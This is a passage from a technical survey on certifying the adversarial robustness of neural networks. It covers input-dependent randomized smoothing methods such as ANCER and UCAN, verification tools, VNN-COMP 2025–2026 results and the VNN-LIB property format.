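With the search, certifying an image took 147 seconds instead of 110 on ResNet-50, and 2.7 seconds instead of 1.6 on ResNet-18. As with the boxes of Liu and colleagues, the certified regions allowed the largest perturbations mostly in the background of the image.

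### When the noise depends on the image

The proof assumes that g uses the same noise at x and at every changed input x′. A system that chooses its noise based on the input would choose different noise at x′, so the certificate computed at x is for a classifier that the system does not use at x′. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) considered the results of several methods, including ANCER, untrustworthy for this reason.

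They also calculated how little the noise may vary. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length. With σ = 1 and the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the length is about 55.4, give or take 0.7. With σ = 0.95, it is about 52.6. A worst-case classifier could tell the two apart by length alone and answer differently. If p_A is 0.999, no certificate is possible once the noise level at x′ drops below this share of the level at x:

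| Dataset | Lowest permissible share |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.4% |

Súkeník and colleagues tested noise that is equal in all directions but whose level varies between inputs, slowly enough for the proof to stay valid. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it did better than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but generally worse at 0.5.

ANCER instead stores every image it has certified, with its class and region. It compares each new image with the stored images of other classes. If the new region overlaps a stored one, ANCER replaces the new region with a ball small enough to avoid the overlap. If the new image lies inside a stored region, ANCER abstains. Abstaining avoids a contradictory answer, but it also fails to return the class that the earlier certificate guaranteed. Eiras and colleagues did not encounter this case in their experiments.

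The memory grows with use, which slows each prediction. The regions also depend on the order in which images arrive. Eiras and colleagues found so few overlaps between regions that the order had almost no effect, and they reported worst-case figures that count every overlap as an abstention. But they tested ordinary images, which lie far apart, whereas an attacker would submit images close to earlier ones. Eiras and colleagues recommend ANCER for offline use, where prediction time matters less.

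Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, raise the more basic objection that it is unclear which classifier the certificate describes, since the memory changes the classifier after every input.

A single set of noise levels for all images needs no memory. Eiras and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network by averaging the levels that ANCER had found for individual images. The average proxy radius was 0.38, compared with 0.57 for equal noise and 0.99 for noise chosen per image. This fits the earlier finding that the best shapes vary more between images on convolutional networks. But the averaged noise may also have been stronger than the noise the network was trained on, and Eiras and colleagues did not test equal noise of the same strength.

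A shared shape worked better on tabular data. Erdemir and colleagues smoothed their fully connected spam detector with noise shaped by the covariance of legitimate accounts. For the network with non-uniform training, this certified 90.1% of samples, compared with 61.8% for equal noise. Their certificate is looser than ANCER's. With 31 features and p_A = 0.99, their formula gives a distance of 1.72 in units of the noise, while the Gaussian formula gives 2.33.

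### UCAN

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* presents UCAN, which applies the rescaling argument to any noise that already has a certificate. Let n be such noise with certified radius R, B an invertible matrix and μ a fixed offset. Adding Bn + μ to the input instead of n gives the certificate

‖B⁻¹δ‖ₚ ≤ R.

The offset moves all noisy copies by the same amount, so it does not appear in the formula, but a well-chosen offset can raise p_A. For Gaussian noise, the paper's formula is identical to ANCER's, although the paper describes its certificates as tighter because they avoid Lipschitz bounds.

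In its experiments, UCAN uses only diagonal matrices, and it sets the noise levels in one of three ways:

- **A fixed pattern.** The noise increases with distance from the centre of the image, where the object usually is.
- **One setting per dataset.** A small network with a constant input learns the noise levels and offsets during training, together with the classifier.
- **One setting per image.** A small convolutional network computes an offset for every pixel of the given image, and another then computes the noise levels.

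The fixed pattern reduced the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and increased it only slightly on the other datasets. The per-dataset setting improved the radius modestly and the proxy radius greatly. The per-image setting did far better than both. The next table compares the per-image setting with ANCER by the share of test images certified at a given radius, which for an ellipsoid is the length of its shortest semi-axis. The first two columns of results are from the ANCER experiments on networks trained with Cohen's method. UCAN used ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

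| Dataset | Radius | Equal noise, fixed | ANCER | UCAN, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 51% | 77% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 27% | 53% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 6% | 17% | 68% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 41% | 62% | 58% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 42% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 29% | 43% |

UCAN's comparison lists ANCER at only 34% for CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0, which is the result for ANCER's weakest network. The 182.6% improvement in UCAN's abstract is a relative increase, from 23% of images certified by the best earlier method to 65% certified by UCAN, on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.25.

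The extra computation is negligible. Certifying an ImageNet image on four GPUs took 27.4 seconds, compared with 27.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing, and training the noise generator took about half an hour.

UCAN saves this time partly by not using ANCER's memory. The paper argues that none is needed because the noise depends only on the clean image and stays the same for every perturbed version of it. The theorem is correct under that condition, but a deployed system under attack receives only the perturbed image. UCAN's prediction algorithm computes the noise from whatever image it receives, so the certificate does not cover its answers under attack.

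The offsets make this especially serious. Given an image of a 7, a noise generator could add a pattern that makes the classifier output "7" under almost any noise. The certified radius would be very large, even if a tiny change to the image made the generator add a pattern for "1" instead. UCAN permits offsets of up to 1 per pixel. On MNIST, it certified 97% of test images at radius 2.25, close to the 99% it classified correctly without perturbation. Offsets that encode the class would produce this result, but the experiments do not test whether they do so.

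The fixed pattern and the per-dataset setting avoid this problem because neither depends on the image. UCAN's valid certificates are therefore the ones with small gains in radius.

### Rotated and unbounded regions

Smoothing can also certify rotated ellipsoids by adding noise that is correlated between pixels. The network still processes each noisy copy with its ordinary convolutions, but the matrix B is hard to store and optimise. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 numbers, a full B has 2.3 × 10¹⁰ entries and takes about 91 GB.

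RANCER, a 2023 extension of ANCER by Rumezhak and colleagues, certifies such ellipsoids. According to *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, RANCER also chooses the noise for each image and has to store it. RANCER certified 48% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.5 and 11% at radius 1.0, fewer than ANCER. But these figures depend only on each ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis, and rotation is meant to lengthen the other axes.

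Pfrommer and colleagues obtain rotated regions from one fixed classifier. They project each image onto its main principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, and add the noise only there. If the columns of U are these directions, the certified region is

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

Changes along the discarded directions can be any size because they are removed before classification. The region therefore has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of possible images.

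On CIFAR-10, they kept 450 of 3,072 directions, which lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points compared with ordinary smoothing. The median certified volume was 10⁷⁰⁶ times ANCER's, or a factor of 1.7 per dimension. On SVHN, with 150 directions, it was 10²⁴⁵³ times ANCER's, or a factor of 6.3 per dimension. They ran ANCER without its memory, which could only increase ANCER's certified volumes.

Pfrommer and colleagues call volume the natural measure for non-uniform regions, but their own results show that it can be a poor measure of the worst case. Within the directions they kept, the certified radii were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so an attacker who stays within these directions faces about the same protection. All the extra volume lies in directions that the classifier ignores.

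Protection in those directions still has some value. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an unprotected convolutional network, a Wide ResNet, using only directions in which the images hardly vary. When allowed to change each pixel by roughly four times as much as ordinary attacks, these attacks succeeded about as often, and people could still easily recognise the images.

### Ellipsoids against boxes

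An ellipsoid's reaches look much larger than a box's because each one applies only when the other features stay unchanged. With n features, the box inside an ellipsoid has reaches smaller by a factor of √n. This factor is 55 for CIFAR-10, so ANCER's largest average proxy radius of 1.77 corresponds to a box with a mean reach of 0.032. For ImageNet the factor is 388, so a proxy radius of 1.98 corresponds to a mean reach of 0.005, little more than one brightness step out of 255.

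The gap remains when the box has the same volume as the ellipsoid instead of fitting inside it. An ellipsoid with a proxy radius of 1.77 in 3,072 dimensions has the same volume as a box with a mean reach of 0.066. A proxy radius therefore cannot be compared directly with the mean reaches that Liu and colleagues report, even though both are geometric means.

Changing the noise distribution would not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that the largest uniform box that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a wide class of noise distributions, and that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice. Bound propagation works with boxes directly and has no such factor, although its bounds loosen in other ways as networks grow.

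Smoothing has produced certificates for much larger convolutional networks than any non-uniform search based on deterministic bounds. However, these certificates apply to the smoothed function, and the bounds on the original network remain as loose as before. The experiments also do not show whether convolution affects the gain from unequal reaches, because ANCER and UCAN were tested only on convolutional networks and the smoothing certificate of Erdemir and colleagues was tested only on fully connected ones.

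## What current tools accept and what competitions record

Unlike randomized smoothing, a certifier that works from a network's weights needs code for every kind of layer. Calling such a certifier "limited to fully connected networks" can mean that its theory covers only these networks, that its inventors tested it only on them, or that its software accepts only them. The theory rarely ruled out convolutional networks, and current software has mostly removed the other two limits.

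### The position in 2018 and since

A table in Boopathy and colleagues' 2018 paper compares CNN-Cert with the main certifiers of the time. Only CNN-Cert has a tick in the column "Exploit CNN structure". A method with a cross may still be able to certify convolutional networks. Boopathy and colleagues ran Fast-Lin and CROWN on such networks after converting the convolutions to matrices.

A convolution can be written as a weight matrix, so a theory that allows any weight matrix also allows convolutions. The theoretical limits in the table therefore concern features other than convolution. A semidefinite method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang has a cross for multiple layers, meaning that it cannot handle deep networks of either kind. Reluplex and Planet, two exact solvers, required ReLU activations and were fast enough only for small networks. Six of the eight rows for earlier methods have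 a cross for pooling.

| Certifier | Original limit | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLU only, small networks | Marabou, which also accepts sigmoids and max-pooling |
| Planet | ReLU only, small networks | BaB, for larger ReLU networks |
| Early semidefinite method | Theory: very few layers | SDP-CROWN, tested on eight convolutional networks |
| Fast-Lin | Software: fully connected ReLU networks | CNN-Cert, which gives the same bounds from kernels |
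| CROWN | Software: convolutions need converting | auto_LiRPA, for general networks |
| Liu and colleagues | Tests and software: fully connected networks | Amoeba, a similar search on LeNet with interval bounds |
| LipSDP | Proofs and tests: fully connected networks | Kernel-based method of Pauli and colleagues |

The replacements for Reluplex and Planet come from König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. König also tested eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier, and grouped the networks by which verifiers could process them: ReLU, ReLU with max-pooling, tanh and sigmoid. All eight verifiers could run on the ReLU group, which contained both fully connected and convolutional networks, so König did not need to group convolutional networks separately.

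Max-pooling was still an obstacle. Of the five verifiers that ran on CPUs, only Marabou accepted networks with max-pooling, and it solved 5 of 400 MNIST problems with up to an hour for each. The best GPU verifier solved 128.

Some of the software limits were unrelated to the mathematics of verification. The verifier Neurify reads images only as arrays with two or four dimensions, and most of the MNIST problems it left unsolved came from networks that take three-dimensional arrays. It solved more problems on the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, however, than any other CPU verifier.

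### Branch and bound

The most successful current tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases when the bounds are inconclusive. Suppose x lies between −1 and 3 and the margin is ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1. With the parallel lower line, 0.75x, the margin is at least 0.25x + 0.1. This bound is −0.15 at x = −1, so the certifier returns "unknown".

Branch and bound now considers the two halves of the ReLU separately. For x ≥ 0 the margin is exactly 0.5x + 0.1, and for x ≤ 0 it is −0.5x + 0.1. Both are at least 0.1, which completes the proof. (α-CROWN could prove this example without splitting, by lowering the slope to 0.5. With many neurons, adjusting the slopes is often not enough.)

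A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so the splitting eventually ends, but k splits can produce 2ᵏ cases. α,β-CROWN bounds many cases at once on a GPU. The "β" refers to how it includes each split's condition, such as x ≥ 0, in the bounds.

A tool can also split the input box, which works well for networks with few inputs. Halving every side of a box with five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, while for a CIFAR-10 image it gives about 10⁹²⁵. Writing a convolution as a matrix changes neither the ReLUs nor the inputs, so the possible splits are the same in both forms.

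### Star sets

Two of the tools in recent competitions, nnenum and NNV, are built around star sets. A star set describes a region as a centre plus a weighted sum of basis vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. For a box around an image, each pixel has its own basis vector, whose only non-zero entry is that pixel's reach, and each weight lies between −1 and 1. The basis vectors therefore already contain the budget vector.

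An affine layer transforms the centre and the basis vectors and leaves the constraints unchanged. If the layer is a convolution, the tool can store the centre and basis vectors as images and convolve each one. With the earlier kernel (1, −1) and budgets ε = (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), the three basis vectors become (0.1, 0), (−0.3, 0.3) and (0, −0.2). Adding their absolute values in each coordinate gives the half-widths found earlier, 0.4 and 0.5. Because the star set keeps a separate vector for each pixel, the middle pixel cancels when the two outputs are summed, as in the earlier pooling examples.

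At a ReLU whose input can have either sign, the tool can split the star in two, which is exact, or enclose the result in a single larger star. It uses linear programming to find the range of an output.

Storing the basis vectors can take a lot of memory. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 pixels has 65,536 neurons, so the basis vectors for that layer contain about 200 million numbers and take up 0.8 GB. After one 3 × 3 convolution, each basis vector has at most 576 non-zero entries, less than 1% of its length. Most of the memory therefore stores zeros, as it does when a convolution is written as an equivalent matrix.

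### Tools in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

Developers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. By the 2024 edition, the competition used standard file formats for the networks and the properties to prove (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*).

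No recent competition entrant handles only fully connected networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and each had entered at least one benchmark with convolutional networks. All thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* had also done so.

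α,β-CROWN won in both years. Besides convolutional networks, it supports recurrent layers and Transformers, the architecture behind language models. PyRAT, third in both years, covers a similar range with zonotopes, which are star sets whose weights have no constraints except the limits −1 and 1. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

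Bright, from the University of Kent, has the narrowest stated scope. Its developers write that it currently supports fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, but it also solved most of the problems on two benchmarks of residual networks. It entered none of the benchmarks with max-pooling or sigmoids. It finished seventh.

nnenum supports every linear layer that the standard software for running these networks supports, including convolutions with any settings. For 2026, its developers changed how it handles sparse transformations such as convolutions so that it uses less memory, and added some support for residual connections. They give no figures for the saving. The efficiency problem that Boopathy and colleagues described in 2018 therefore still concerned at least one tool eight years later.

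Fully connected form also remains useful as a common format. The networks in the TLLVerifyBench benchmark naturally consist of several parallel paths. The benchmark stacks each network's paths into a single fully connected network because many tools accept nothing else, and the resulting weight matrices are mostly zeros. Liu and colleagues proposed the same kind of rewriting for convolutions.

### Solved problems

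A competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on nine benchmarks and the number of problems Bright solved. The convolutional networks may also contain fully connected layers.

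| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully connected** | | | | | | |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 179 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 937 |
| CORA (images) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 149 |
| **Convolutional** | | | | | | |
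| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 | – |
| MalBeWare (malware) | 0.1–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 121 | 29 | 149 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 99 |
| CIFAR-100 (residual) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 122 |
| TinyImageNet (residual) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 140 |
| VGGNet16 (with max-pooling) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | – |

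α,β-CROWN left 16% of the problems unsolved on the fully connected CORA benchmark, 20% on CIFAR-100 and none on VGGNet16, by far the largest network. These differences cannot measure the effect of convolution, because almost everything else changes from one benchmark to the next.

The benchmarks differ in their perturbations. Some VGGNet16 problems change only a single pixel, and MetaRoom moves a camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Time limits range from an average of 30 seconds per problem for CORA to 20 minutes for VGGNet16. Training also varies, and the CORA benchmark includes networks with ordinary training and with two kinds of robust training.

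The choice of problems also has a large effect. For a benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six convolutional networks, and it timed out on 5% of them with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Kaulen then picked 60 problems, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, the same tool failed to solve 37% of these problems on the same networks, with an average limit of six minutes.

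The α,β-CROWN team likewise removed from the CIFAR-100 benchmark every image that plain CROWN could verify. This helps explain why SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved no properties on that benchmark. On MalBeWare it proved 120, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

Agate, an unfinished tool based on interval propagation and input splitting, got all 254 of its correct answers on fully connected benchmarks. This is weak evidence that convolutional networks are harder, because those benchmarks have at most 100 inputs, which suits input splitting, and a bug invalidated the counterexamples Agate found on all other benchmarks.

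The ranking of tools also depends on the networks. On König's MNIST networks with ReLUs, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of 2,500 problems and another GPU verifier, BaDNB, solved 1,188. On the CIFAR-10 networks, BaDNB solved 2,332 and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. König used default settings, whereas competition entrants can tune their tools to each benchmark.

Tools can score points for correct answers they have not proved. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, but the tool still received full marks on TLLVerifyBench. The competition's organisers want to require machine-checkable proofs eventually, but did not in 2026.

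A fair test of the two kinds of layer would give the tools the same convolutional network twice, once with its kernels and once with equivalent matrices. None of the benchmarks in the 2026 report does this. The ReluSplitter benchmark comes closest to holding the function fixed, because it replaces a network with an equivalent one that is harder to verify, in which more ReLUs switch between active and inactive. It includes both fully connected and convolutional networks, but the published totals combine them.

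### Unequal boxes in the VNN-LIB format

The competition's format for properties, VNN-LIB, has no special notation for a radius. Each input gets its own lower and upper limit. For three inputs of 0.5 and the budgets (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), the central part of a file looks like this:

```
(assert (>= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.8))
(assert (>= X[2] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[2] 0.7))
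(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

The last line describes a failure: class 1 scores at least as high as class 0. If the tool returns "unsat", no input in the box satisfies all the lines, so the network assigns class 0 to every input there. A uniform region takes the same number of lines, but the gap between the lower and upper limits is the same for every input variable.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of the format, and its example of a file in the older version also bounds each input separately. A file declares the shapes of a network's input and output but does not restrict the layers between them. The format therefore treats a box with unequal sides around an image the same way for fully connected and convolutional networks.

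The new version's grammar also allows sums and products of inputs, so a user could specify a rotated box or an ellipsoid, but not every tool could use such a region. According to NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, NNV reads the input limits into one vector of lower bounds and one of upper bounds, which can describe only an axis-aligned box.

Several benchmarks for convolutional networks already contain boxes whose ranges differ in width. In MetaRoom, the limits for each pixel are the lowest and highest values it takes as the camera moves, so a pixel that changes more gets a wider range. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright each proved 93 of these boxes safe. The boxes contain many images that no camera movement could produce, because real movements change the pixels together.

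The robustness problems in Collins RUL are more extreme. They vary between 2 and 16 of the network's 400 to 800 inputs and fix the rest, so most entries of the budget vector are zero. Seven tools solved every problem in that benchmark. The safeNLP benchmark uses fully connected networks, and each of its boxes is the smallest one that contains the numerical representations of several rewordings of a sentence.

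Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples slightly outside the box, within a fixed tolerance. In an unequal box, this tolerance has a larger relative effect where the reach is small. A tolerance of 0.0001 would lengthen a reach of 0.1 by 0.1%, but a reach of 0.001 by 10%. Since 2026, a counterexample must lie strictly within the stated limits.

### Checking a box and finding one

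In all these problems, the box is given. Roy and colleagues define a query as a check of whether some input satisfies every assertion, with the limits set as fixed numbers. Finding the largest safe box is a different problem, because the limits are unknown and every input between them must be safe. VNN-LIB cannot express this problem, or even the question of whether a safe box of a given volume exists. The competition awards 10 points for a proof whatever the size of the region, so its scoring does not reward finding a larger one.

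A separate program can still search by sending a verifier one box after another, as Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen do with MaRVeL. But MaRVeL also needs the inputs with the smallest margin, which standard competition tools don't return. If the box is safe, these tools return only "unsat", which doesn't show which sides could be extended.

If the box is unsafe, the tool returns a counterexample, and the program can shrink one side to exclude it. Suppose two features have reaches of 0.1 and 0.3, and a counterexample changes them by 0.09 and 0.15. Cutting the first reach to just under 0.09 keeps almost 90% of the volume, while cutting the second to just under 0.15 keeps only half. But the smaller cut may leave other counterexamples nearby. If the counterexample lies in a corner of the box, the smallest cut that excludes it removes almost nothing, so the search could take a very large number of queries.

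Each query can also be slow. At the 100-second limit of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, 1,000 queries would take up to 28 hours per image. The gradient search of Liu and colleagues avoids most of these queries but needs differentiable bounds, such as those CROWN computes without splitting. SuperSimple's results suggest that such bounds would be tight enough for some convolutional networks, including those in MalBeWare, but too loose for others. A search could use these bounds to choose the box's shape and leave the final check to branch and bound, which might prove a larger box of the same shape.
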